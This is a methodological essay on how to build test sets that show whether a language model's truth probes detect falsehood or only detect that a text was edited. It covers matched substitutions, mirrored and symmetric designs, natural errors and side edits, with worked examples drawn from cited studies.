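*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) keeps only genuine VitaminC revisions that change a number, and only claims that the sentence clearly supports or refutes. About 47% of the genuine revisions change a number. After this filtering, the test portion of VitaminC yields 11,887 claim-sentence pairs from 3,701 revisions. These include 5,227 cases where one version of the sentence supports a claim and the other refutes it solely because of a number. The sentences have a median length of 26 words, so they give a model far less context than a typical question-answering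 passage.

Genuine revisions have a more basic weakness as a control, because they may not distinguish a truth probe from a probe that detects clumsy substitutions. Wikipedia editors usually write fluently, and a recent model may have seen the revised sentence in training, which could make it more familiar to the model than the original. Both probes would then score the revision as true. Revisions are therefore most useful alongside false edits that are equally fluent. Revisions made after the model's training ended have a separate problem, because the true passage may contradict what the model learned.

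### Matching true and false edits

"The German Empire" and "the Ottoman Empire" work well as a true and a false replacement in the sentence about Germany. The United States never declared war on the Ottoman Empire, so the edited sentences differ by one word and only the first is true. "Taiwan" would also make the sentence false, but it is shorter than "the German Empire" and looks out of place in 1917.

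The following procedure produces pairs of this kind:

1. Write down the claim, and mark every word or phrase in the passage that expresses its answer. Include abbreviations, adjectives and partial names.
2. Choose a true replacement and draw up a list of false ones of the same type.
3. Put both replacements in the same places, and make the same number of changes in each version. If the false version needs another change to stay coherent, such as a new surname for a spouse, make a harmless change at the same place in the true version.
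4. Count the length of each replacement in the tokens of the model under test, and discard false candidates whose length differs from that of the true replacement.
5. Of those left, keep candidates about as common as the true replacement, using Wikipedia page views or counts from a training corpus.
6. Compute how probable the model finds each replacement in its place, and choose the closest false candidate.
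7. Have the same person, program or language model make both edits under the same instructions.
8. Search both versions for leftover mentions of the old answer, and correct the grammar around the new one.
9. Ask someone who does not know the intended labels to check whether each claim is true.

Experimenters will often be unable to match the two cells on everything at once. They can then discard the worst-matched pairs and report the average differences in length, frequency and probability that remain between the cells.

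### Leftover mentions

In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied how to make language models follow passages that contradict what they learned in training. One of their controls required removing an answer from each passage completely, but replacing only the exact string left another form of the answer in about a third of the items.

| Answer | Form left behind | Occurrences |
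|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | Catholic | 164 |
| Zen | Buddhism | 89 |
| Judaism | Jewish | 70 |
| Americas | America | 53 |
| BBC | British Broadcasting Corporation | 14 |

To solve this, Ho and colleagues searched the passages for possible variants and rejected false matches by hand, such as "interface" in a search for "Intel". They replaced the longest forms first, because replacing "Jew" first would damage "Jewish". They also fitted each replacement to its grammatical role, so that "a devout Catholic" became "a devout Jain" and not "a devout Jainism". Finally, they checked that the new names did not already occur in any of their 682 passages, which ruled out Zurich because it appeared in three.

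Leftover mentions of the old answer can change a model's behavior considerably. Ho and colleagues also used web passages in which only the first mention of the answer had been replaced, and they instructed each model to follow the passage. Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's new answer on 85% of the items where no old answer remained and 61% of the items where one did. Gemma-2-9B did so on 77% and 37%. The two groups contain different questions, so the leftovers may not explain the whole gap.

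A leftover mention of the original name affects the two cells differently. If the program misses one "Germany" in each version, the passage that now says "the German Empire" stays consistent, but the passage that now says "the Ottoman Empire" contradicts itself about which country is in question. A probe could detect that contradiction, which appears only in the false version. The experimenter therefore needs to remove every leftover, because having equal numbers in both cells isn't enough.

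### Length and coherence

Length differences can arise even when a program replaces names only with names of the same type. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) altered Wikipedia paragraphs in two ways. Random substitution replaced each name with a random one of the same type. Coherent substitution applied one mapping throughout the collection, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo".

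The altered paragraphs were about 28 characters longer than the originals under both methods. Random substitution changed a median of eight names per paragraph, so the difference was a few characters per name. But only 1% of the pairs had equal length, so discarding the unequal pairs afterward would leave about 20 of the 2,000 test pairs, too few to be practical. A better approach is to generate several candidates for each passage and choose by length before making the edit.

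A length difference of less than one token can lead to a wrong conclusion. In another experiment, Krestnikov trained small language models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error from a consistent false rule. The models gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, where 50% means no preference, so they seemed to slightly prefer the false rule. But the false solutions were on average 0.58 tokens shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. For problems with solutions of equal length, the correct solution's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov had originally attributed the shortfall to the simplicity of the false rules, but withdrew that explanation.

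The choice between random and coherent substitution also affects which true edits make a fair comparison. Random substitution breaks the usual associations between names, for example by putting Paris in Japan. An alias creates no such clash, so a probe that detects incoherence could separate random substitutions from alias edits without detecting falsehood. Coherent substitution is a fairer comparison for aliases because it keeps the names consistent with each other. It may not make the whole passage consistent, since a paragraph that now says "Japan" may still describe French food or history.

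Krestnikov's language models also illustrate why coherence matters. When tested on pairs of original and altered paragraphs, models trained on a mixture of true and coherently altered text favored the original only 46% to 49% of the time, so they had learned no preference for the true version. With random substitution, the figure was about 70%, but Krestnikov draws no conclusion from it. A random error can take many forms, each rare, so a model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data would favor the original almost every time.

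### Token probability

Probability deserves its own check because, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns, a truth probe may be tracking how likely a text is. A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it. The probability of a replacement r with tokens r₁ to rₙ is the product of these values, which is easier to handle as a sum of logarithms:

log P(r) = log P(r₁ | text before r₁) + … + log P(rₙ | text before rₙ)

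For example, if a name has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.1. Each additional token usually makes the product smaller, which is one reason to match length first. The formula also ignores everything after the replacement. "London" may be probable at the start of a sentence but make "Washington Monument" improbable later, so the experimenter should also compare the probability of the remaining text.

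Matching on probability skews the selection of claims, however. A model that has learned a fact will usually give the true answer a higher probability than a false one. Requiring equal probabilities therefore favors true claims with unusually low probabilities and false claims with unusually high ones. In the extreme case, the only pairs left would be those where the model has no stored information about which claim is true, and even a probe that read the model's knowledge perfectly would fail on them.

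One compromise is to estimate probability with a smaller model that has learned fewer facts, or to put each name in a neutral sentence that does not reveal the answer. Matching on either estimate accounts for how unusual a name is while preserving more of the difference due to factual knowledge. An experimenter can also report the probe's results with and without strict matching. If the probe separates true and false edits only in the unmatched set, it could be tracking likelihood, or the matched set could contain too few facts that the model has learned.

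### Altering true and false statements alike

Editing can also weaken the truth signal itself. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) applied the same alterations to true and false statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered clauses to resemble the speech of the Star Wars character Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. These changes are meant to preserve meaning, so they should not affect whether a statement is true. The researchers trained new probes on each altered version and measured how well the probes separated true statements from false ones.

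They compared each AUROC with the average perplexity of the statements. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Higher perplexity means that a text is less predictable to the model. Haller and colleagues used perplexity to estimate how far a statement was from the model's training data. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they confirmed that statements with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rarer in that data.

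For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of simple true and false statements, every method had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the statements were altered. The methods separated true from false less well as the text became more surprising, as measured by perplexity. The slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.43 for a linear probe, about the same for a small neural network, and −0.64 for a third method, which asks the model whether the statement is correct and uses the probability of its answer.

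The slopes for the neural-network probe varied widely between models and datasets. MMLU, the second dataset in this table, consists of exam questions paired with right or wrong answers.

| Model | Simple statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |

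Haller and colleagues conclude that representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to training data. The Llama results support this, but the Gemma models show little or no decline on MMLU. The size of the slopes is also hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but they go below −1, which is impossible with a single predictor if both variables are standardized. The slopes must be scaled some other way, so they are useful for comparisons but do not directly give a loss of AUROC.

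The probes were retrained because the direction that separates true from false may change when text contains typos. A probe trained on clean text could then fail even if the activations still contain the information, but a new probe can find the new direction. If the new probe also fails, the more likely explanation is that the information has become harder to extract. Retraining therefore tests the model's representation rather than how well one fixed probe transfers between the two kinds of text.

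Earlier work found that probes trained on plain statements often fail on negated ones. When Haller and colleagues trained their neural-network probe on negated statements, its AUROC did not fall. They concluded that the earlier failures came from the trained probes rather than from the underlying representation.

A crossed design tests the fixed probe, and retraining the probe can hide the problem the design is meant to detect. In an invented example, a probe's score is 2x − y − 2.5, where x and y are the two numbers in an activation. Editing subtracts 2 from x and adds 1 to y, whether the statement is true or false.

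| Statement | Activation | Score from the fixed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited and true | (3, 1) | 2.5 |
| Unedited and false | (1, 2) | −2.5 |
| Edited and true | (1, 2) | −2.5 |
| Edited and false | (−1, 3) | −7.5 |

Among the edited statements, the true one still scores higher, so the AUROC is 1. A probe trained on edited text would also separate them perfectly. But the fixed probe labels both edited statements false and gives the edited true statement the same score as the unedited false one. Each test set in Haller and colleagues' experiment contains statements altered in one way, so it cannot reveal this shift in scores. To find it, the experimenter has to train the probe once, freeze it, and compare its scores for edited and unedited passages.

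The results from retrained probes still give a rough upper limit on how well a fixed probe can do. If a probe retrained on heavily altered text cannot separate true statements from false ones, a fixed probe of the same kind will hardly do better, so its low scores are little evidence of whether it tracks editing. However, Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so a truth signal that had moved to another layer would have looked weaker than it was.

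Their translation results also show that matching on probability isn't enough. Translation barely changed perplexity, yet it reduced the neural-network probe's AUROC more than perplexity would predict. Two equally probable edits can disturb the truth signal by different amounts, so a translated true passage would be a poor match for a false passage with one swapped name.

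## Unedited passages that are false

An alteration tracker is a probe whose output depends on whether a text was edited, so it gives a high truth score to any unedited passage, even a false one. Unedited false text would expose such a probe, but it is harder to obtain than edited true text because the experimenter has to find it and then establish that it is false.

### Sources of natural falsehood

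Each source of natural falsehood differs from ordinary true text in other ways too, and a probe could respond to any of them.

| Source | What establishes the label | New confound |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | A reference work that contradicts the belief | Genre and plausibility |
| Outdated articles | A later version or a dated record | Date, and subjects that change often |
| Hoaxes | The editors who exposed them | Author, period, and subjects that don't exist |
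| Fact-checked political statements | A fact-checker's verdict | Speaker, topic, and the choice of what to check |
| Errors that models make unprompted | A search for the facts or the cited work | Machine authorship and difficult questions |

Misconceptions can show whether a probe detects truth or popular belief, because many people believe them. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a standard collection, as misconception questions. But misconceptions sound plausible, unlike most of the false statements that probes learn from, and a model may have learned the misconception itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that a truth probe may capture some other property when applied to falsehoods that people believed in an earlier era. The paper also found that the direction separating these falsehoods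 from others was nearly at right angles to the truth direction.

Outdated text was true when someone wrote it. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. In an article saved the month before, that claim is now false as a description of the present but still true as of June 2019, so it needs a date. Outdated facts also tend to concern records, totals and officeholders, so the true comparison passages should come from articles of the same age and cover facts of the same kind that have not changed.

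Wikipedia hoaxes differ from legitimate articles in both topic and date. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) combines 311 proven hoaxes with about 30,000 legitimate articles on similar topics, such as newly discovered species. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) compares each hoax with legitimate articles created on the same day. Most hoaxes in its sample appeared between 2005 and 2007, so without matching by date, a probe could score well by recognizing old articles. The experimenter should leave out legitimate articles into which someone later inserted a false fact, because those are edited.

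Many hoaxes describe things that don't exist. Qiu and colleagues gave models 500 English encyclopedia-style texts about made-up subjects and asked whether each contained errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93% of them and GPT-5.4 for 92%. A probe might likewise give a hoax a low score because the name is unfamiliar, rather than because the text is false.

With political statements, the wording alone can reveal much of the verdict. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) trained a language model to predict the verdicts in two collections of fact-checked claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus. The model was more accurate when it received only the claim than when it also received the second sentence supplied with each claim. This result shows that tests on such data need a text-only baseline. It does not show that evidence is useless, because the second sentence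 in these collections is not evidence.

Model errors are the most relevant to how people would use a truth probe, but Qiu and colleagues describe them as infrequent, unpredictable, different for every model and expensive to label. The labels can also be unreliable. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used a database check and a language model with web search to decide whether the citations in models' answers were real. In a sample Naboulsi checked by hand, only 48 of 60 citations labeled as fabricated were fabricated. If a fifth of a "false" class is true, even a perfect probe will have an AUROC of only about 0.90.

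### The mirrored design

An experimenter who only adds natural falsehoods to a set of true passages replaces one confound with another. If the true passages come from guidebooks and the false ones from travel blogs, a probe can separate them by detecting which ones come from blogs. A mirrored design avoids this by editing both sources in opposite directions. The experimenter falsifies a copy of each true passage and corrects a copy of each false one. In an invented example, the edits might change which city is named as the capital of Australia.

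| Source | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Guidebook | True: "Visitors to Canberra, Australia's capital, should book early." | False: "Visitors to Sydney, Australia's capital, should book early." |
| Travel blog | False: "We landed in Sydney, the capital of Australia, on Monday." | True: "We landed in Canberra, the capital of Australia, on Monday." |

Each source now supplies one true and one false passage. A probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 for truth if its score depends only on whether the passage comes from a guidebook, only on whether it was edited, or on a weighted sum of the two.

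The comparisons within a passage run across the rows. The two guidebook sentences share everything except the name, as do the two blog sentences, so differences in genre, author and date cancel out. Suppose a probe gives the following truth scores, which are also invented:

| Source | Unedited | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidebook | 2.0 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Travel blog | −2.0 | 0.5 | +2.5 |

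Let t be the amount that truth adds to the score and e the amount that editing subtracts. Editing makes the guidebook passage false, so its score changes by −t − e = −3.5. Editing makes the blog passage true, so its score changes by t − e = 2.5. Solving gives t = 3.0 and e = 0.5, so this probe responds mainly to truth and slightly to editing. If it responded only to editing, both scores would fall by the same amount.

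A comparison down a column involves two different passages. The probe's scores for the unedited sentences differ by 4.0, of which 3.0 is due to truth and 1.0 to the probe scoring guidebooks higher. An experimenter who compared only unedited text would count that extra 1.0 as sensitivity to truth.

The calculation assumes that editing lowers the probe's score by the same amount whether the edit falsifies a passage or corrects it. The amounts will often differ, because a falsification usually replaces an expected word with a less expected one, and a correction does the opposite. If the edit itself lowered the score by 1.0 in falsified passages and had no effect in corrected ones, the estimate of t would be 0.5 too high.

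The remedy is to make both a true and a false edit to every passage. The experimenter could also reword the guidebook sentence as "Canberra, the Australian capital", which keeps it true, and give the blog sentence a different error, "Melbourne, the capital of Australia". They can then compare a true and a false edited version of the same passage.

No published study seems to have tested a truth probe on a mirrored set of passages, but the design has worked in research on sentiment. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected positive and negative film reviews and paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of each one while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The dataset has 2,440 original reviews, each with one revision.

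The table shows the accuracy of one of their classifiers, a small neural network called a Bi-LSTM.

| Training data | Tested on originals | Tested on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revisions | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

A classifier trained on the originals could use anything that happened to correlate with sentiment, such as a film's genre. When the workers reversed a review's sentiment, the genre stayed the same, so a classifier that relied on genre failed. Training on both versions removed the association. The edits still left traces, and the language model BERT could tell originals from revisions with 77.3% accuracy. But those traces did not predict sentiment, because the workers had made positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive.

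### What still differs between the sources

Mirroring balances the number of true and false passages from each source, but the sources still differ in the kinds of error they contain. A travel writer may mistake a larger city for a country's capital, while a program that picks names at random might choose a city in another country. Qiu and colleagues found that language models make errors especially often in numbers and dates. If the natural errors come from a language model, the experimenter should falsify many numbers and dates in the true passages.

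The choice of edits limits what the data can test. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyzes training sets whose edits change only some of the features that determine a label. Under certain conditions, a classifier trained on them does worse than one trained without edited examples, because it learns to neglect the features that the editors did not change. A mirrored set made entirely of name swaps would similarly show little about how a probe handles false dates.

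Natural falsehoods also vary in how easily they can be corrected. An article about an invented species has no correct version, so hoaxes can rarely fill the corrected cell. Many misconceptions can be corrected only by adding "not", which would make negation a sign of truth in that source. Misconceptions that can be corrected by changing a name, date or number are safer. A blog that misnames the capital may contain other mistakes that remain after that one is corrected, so the experimenter should check the neighboring sentences or keep the passage short.

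The same principle applies when researchers put falsehoods into the model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained probes on models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents. It also implanted true facts this way and included them in the probes' training data. Otherwise, the probes could have identified the false facts by features associated with synthetic data.

### Symmetric fact-checking data

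In the Australian example, the passages that say "Canberra" are true and those that say "Sydney" are false, so a probe could separate them by the city's name alone. Researchers on automated fact-checking met a similar problem in the FEVER dataset, where a system must decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on the claims without the evidence, and it chose the right label 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer.

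The main reason was that annotators often produced false claims by adding a negation to a true one, so 83% of the training examples containing "did not" were labeled "refutes". World knowledge seems to have contributed less. Another claim-only classifier was 57.3% accurate when it started with word representations learned from other text, and still 54.1% accurate with random ones.

Schuster and colleagues then built a symmetric test set, in which every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a second pair that has the same relation but states a contrary fact. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four combinations.

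| Claim | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| "Tim Roth is an English actor." | Supports | Refutes |
| "Tim Roth is an American actor." | Refutes | Supports |

Every word in a claim now occurs equally often with each label, so a classifier that reads only the claim can do no better than chance. Schuster and colleagues used this procedure to expand 239 original pairs to 956. Two annotators checked 285 of these and agreed with the labels in 94% of cases. NSMN, the leading system in the FEVER competition, was 81.8% accurate on ordinary FEVER claims but 58.7% accurate on the symmetric set. The accuracy of BERT with access to the evidence fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

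Later training methods recovered only part of the loss. The best method compared in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) was 66.25% accurate on the symmetric set.

These labels record whether the evidence supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. Tim Roth is English regardless of the evidence sentence, so a truth probe should score the first claim above the second in both columns. A probe that detects agreement between claim and evidence would instead give scores that match the labels. Unlike a set of isolated statements, this set can therefore separate truth from agreement with a document.

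The claims also nearly form a mirrored design. The evidence supports the claim in 99 of the original pairs and refutes it in 140, so the rewriting turned 99 true claims into false ones and about 140 false claims into true ones. Some of the new claims need checking because annotators added details. In one, Stanley Williams, a member of a Los Angeles street gang, moved from Cuba to California at 15.

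It is not a full mirrored design, for two reasons. First, FEVER's original false claims are not natural, since annotators made them by altering true ones. Second, the original evidence sentences come from Wikipedia and the new ones contradict them, so whether an evidence sentence was rewritten still almost perfectly predicts whether it is false.

When a truth probe is given statements without evidence, the same claim can't appear with both labels unless its truth changes over time. The experimenter can still balance the words, so that "Canberra" is the right answer in passages about Australia's capital and the wrong answer in passages about its largest city, Sydney.

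### From planted errors to natural ones

Detectors trained on planted errors may not recognize natural ones. *Mycelium*, a review of tests for detecting model errors (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), distinguishes three kinds of test data by origin. Natural data contains errors that models made in an ordinary task. Semi-natural data contains errors that models made under conditions that encourage them, such as withholding the document needed to answer a question. Synthetic data contains errors that someone created directly. Belikova and Rykov warn that success on synthetic data may not carry over to natural errors, but they did not run an experiment to measure the difference.

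In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) did run one, on reviews of scientific papers. A language model inserted false statements into human-written reviews, for instance by changing a number or misattributing a result, and the researchers trained detectors to tell the altered reviews from the originals. Two experts then compared 1,161 unaltered reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference with the papers and found errors in 20 of the reviews. In a separate analysis of reviews from the same conference, the researchers confirmed 11 errors among 200 cases that their detector had flagged. One of these errors was writing "phi-3" for a model called Phi-2, and another was describing a lower bound as an upper bound. The table shows how detectors did on the 1,161 reviews that the experts read.

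| Detector | Natural errors found | False alarms among 1,141 correct reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 of 20 | 252 (22.1%) |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 of 20 | 337 (29.5%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 of 20 | 376 (33.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 of 20 | 3 (0.3%) |

These reviews belong to the unedited column of a crossed design, so they can test whether the trained detector responds only to signs of machine editing. If it did, it should have flagged the reviews with errors about as often as those without errors, which would be four or five of the 20. It flagged all 20, which makes that explanation very unlikely even with such a small sample. Review length could explain part of the difference, since a longer review gives the reviewer more chances to make a mistake and the detector more chances to flag something.

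The sample is too small to show that training on planted errors helped the detector find natural ones. The 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 20 is 83% to 100%, and for 19 out of 20 it is 75% to almost 100%. The untrained model already had most of the ability. The reduction in false alarms is better established because it rests on far more reviews, but the trained detector's false alarm rate was still high. On reviews from the same conference with planted errors, its reported accuracy and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 13%. Lin and colleagues selected the reviews for that test partly for agreement with the paper's final assessment, so those reviews may have been easier to recognize as correct.

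A larger sample would take a lot of expert work to collect. Errors occurred in 1.7% of the reviews, so experts would have to check about 11,600 reviews against their papers to find 200 with errors.

Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on planted errors and tested them on outside datasets. The models improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on records of AI agents' actions. This is only partly a test of natural errors, because Belikova and Rykov classify one of the outside datasets, HaluEval, as synthetic.

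*Grounding Probes* (2026) tested transfer in the other direction, using probes on the activations of a model that had not written the text. It trained the probes on RAGTruth, a collection of natural errors in answers based on documents, and tested them on HaluEval. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue, and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. The lack of dialogue in RAGTruth may explain the lower dialogue scores, but RAGTruth does contain summaries, so an unfamiliar task can't explain the weak result for those.

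Naboulsi provides the closest test of a truth probe on natural errors. Naboulsi trained the probe on activations of Tülu-3-8B, an open chat model, using 4,026 true and false statements built from two question-answering datasets, one of them TruthfulQA. The probe had an AUROC of 0.947 on held-out statements. Naboulsi then applied it to 4,587 citations that the same model had produced, of which 2,363 were labeled "fabricated". The AUROC was 0.434, and 30% of the probes trained on randomly shuffled labels were at least as far from chance. Probes at other layers did no better than 0.528.

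The citations differed from the training statements in format as well as origin, and a citation is only part of a sentence, so this result doesn't show that truth probes fail on natural errors in general. Naboulsi therefore interprets it as a failure of transfer, not as evidence that the activations lack the information.

A new probe trained on citations from other questions distinguished real citations from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.886. Neither editing nor a difference in who wrote the text can explain this result, because the same model wrote all the citations and nobody altered them. Naboulsi also trained a probe to predict each question's difficulty, and its output barely distinguished real citations from fabricated ones, with an AUROC of 0.522. The citation probe could still be responding to something else that accompanies fabrication, such as how familiar a title or an author's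 name is to the model.

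## Edits to spans that do not bear on the claim

Most of the true edits described so far change the words that state the claim. An irrelevant-span edit changes another part of the passage instead, so the claim and its truth value stay the same. It shows whether a probe reacts to any edit or only to a change in the claim. If changing a name in a neighboring sentence lowers the truth score as much as a false claim does, the probe is not measuring whether the claim is true.

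### Three kinds of side edit

Suppose a passage reads "President Wilson asked Congress to act on April 2. The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917." The second sentence is the claim. The first is a side sentence, which an experimenter could edit in three ways.

| Edit | Side sentence after the edit | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo edit | "President Wilson called on Congress to act on April 2." | One verb, no facts |
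| Side rewrite | "On April 2, Congress received a request to act from President Wilson." | Most of the wording, no facts |
| False side detail | "President Taft asked Congress to act on April 2." | One name, which makes the sentence false |

A placebo edit changes none of the factors under study. It shows how much the score moves when someone edits the text at all, which can be a lot. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, studied two language models that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. In a test on 60 papers, adding a single space moved the predictions about half as much as rewriting a paragraph did.

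Synonym swaps can disrupt probes too. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty direction" in models trained to give wrong answers. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording. When the researchers replaced individual words in 106 held-out questions, it fell to 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B. Shifting every score by the same amount would not change AUROC, so the edits must have disrupted most of the ranking. However, these edits changed the question itself, and a synonym in a side sentence would probably disrupt the probe less.

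A side rewrite disturbs more text than a placebo edit without adding a falsehood. A false side detail is the closest match for a falsified claim because it can introduce the same features, such as an unexpected name, a clash with the context or a contradiction of stored knowledge. But it also makes part of the passage false.

### Four versions of one passage

The four-version design crosses an edit to the claim with an edit to a span that does not bear on it. The scores in this example are invented. Naming Bulgaria makes the claim false because the United States never declared war on it in World War I.

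| Version | President named | Country named | Truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Wilson | Germany | 2.0 |
| Side edited | Taft | Germany | 1.4 |
| Claim edited | Wilson | Bulgaria | −1.5 |
| Both edited | Taft | Bulgaria | −1.8 |

Four comparisons each change one span and hold the other fixed.

| Comparison | Fall in score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original to side edited | 0.6 | Effect of a disturbance that leaves the claim true |
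| Original to claim edited | 3.5 | Effect of falsifying the claim, including the effect of editing at all |
| Side edited to both edited | 3.2 | Effect of falsifying the claim in a passage that already contains an edit |
| Claim edited to both edited | 0.3 | Effect of the side edit when the claim is already false |

If the two edits are well matched, the part of the fall specific to the claim is 3.5 minus 0.6, or 2.9. This is also the difference in score between the side-edited and claim-edited versions. Each contains one swapped name, so a probe that only detects swaps would give them the same score.

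Suppose another probe scores the original at 2.0 and the three edited versions at −1.5. It detects whether the passage contains any edit. An ordinary substitution dataset has only the original and claim-edited versions, and the two probes' scores are identical on both.

Passages differ in their baseline scores, so the experimenter should calculate score differences within each passage before averaging. *Decodability Is Not Validity* also reports the average size of the change regardless of direction. Otherwise, a side edit that raises half the scores and lowers the other half could seem to have no effect.

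### Labeling the claim or the whole passage

The side-edited version contains a true claim and a false detail, so its label is true if the experimenter labels only the claim and false if the experimenter labels the whole passage. For placebo edits and side rewrites, the label is the same either way because every statement remains true.

The choice determines which probe scores best. The table gives the AUROC of three ideal probes on the four versions, with a tie counted as half a correct ranking.

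| The probe gives a high score only if | AUROC with claim labels | AUROC with passage labels |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 1 | 0.83 |
| Every statement is true | 0.75 | 1 |
| Nobody edited the passage | 0.75 | 1 |

With passage labels, all three edited versions are false and only the original is true, so "false" and "edited" coincide again. A detector of editing therefore gets a perfect score, while a probe that tracks the claim perfectly does not. Claim labels fix this, but the detector still does better than chance because it ranks the original above both versions with a false claim.

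The last two probes in the table have the same AUROC under either labeling. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to rewrite a span that does not bear on the claim while keeping that span true. This rewrite lowers the score of a probe that detects editing, but not the score of a probe that checks whether every statement is true.

Passage labels still make sense when the goal is to detect any falsehood in a document. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses them for statements joined by "and". Each half is independently true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so the whole statement is true half the time.

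Such labels carry less information about any one claim as the passage gets longer. For half of all ten-statement passages to be entirely true, each statement must be true with probability 0.93. A given statement in a false passage is then still true 87% of the time. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* by labeling the same texts at several levels. In the first stage of editing, a language model rewrites about 15% of a document's sentences. The document then counts as AI-edited, but the other sentences keep their human label.

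Another solution is to take each claim out of the passage. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) trained probes on single claims, each preceded by a prompt that names the subject. This removes the ambiguity about the label, but it can't show whether the surrounding text affects the probe's score.

### When a false detail lowers trust in a true claim

A false side detail might lower the probe's score by making the language model less confident in the claim, so a lower score doesn't have to mean that the probe detects editing. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They checked this in news articles in which annotators had labeled events for factuality. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were false.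 Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

When false statements cluster in text, a model can predict that text better by assigning more probability to falsehoods after the first one. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of two facts that were either both correct or both random. The models learned to represent whether the first fact was correct in a way that a linear probe could read. After a false first fact, their predictions of the second were less confident.

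In the four-version example, the fall of 0.6 could therefore come from the swapped name itself or from reduced trust in the passage. To tell which, the experimenter can substitute an unusual but true name, such as "President Thomas Woodrow Wilson", and compare the effect. If that edit is equally surprising but barely changes the score, reduced trust is the better explanation. Either way, a user who wants to judge the claim alone gets a score that depends partly on the surrounding text.

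### Where the probe reads

The effect of a side edit depends on which tokens the probe uses. In a model that processes text from left to right, an edit can change activations only at the edited tokens and those after them.

| Reading position | Side edit before the claim | Side edit after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | Can change the score | Can change the score |
| Average over all tokens | Can act through the side sentence and the claim | Can act through the side sentence but not the claim |
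| Tokens of the claim | Can change the score | Cannot change the score |

The side sentence has to come before the claim. If it comes after, a probe that reads the claim's tokens will pass the test automatically, so passing is not evidence about the probe.

A probe that reads the final token may respond mainly to the last sentence. Many truth probes are trained on single statements, where the last token always follows the claim. If the passage ends with a side sentence, such a probe might react more to a false side detail than to a false claim, even if it detects falsehood well. Putting the claim last avoids this problem, and testing both orders would show how large it is.

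When a linear probe is applied to the average activation over a passage, its score equals the average of its scores for the individual tokens, so an early edit can affect more of those scores than a late one. In a 30-token passage, an edit at token 2 can affect 29 scores, while one at token 20 can affect only 11. The average also includes tokens that come before the passage has asserted anything. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until the next word, yet common probes gave confident labels to tokens such as "city" and "of" in sentences of this kind.

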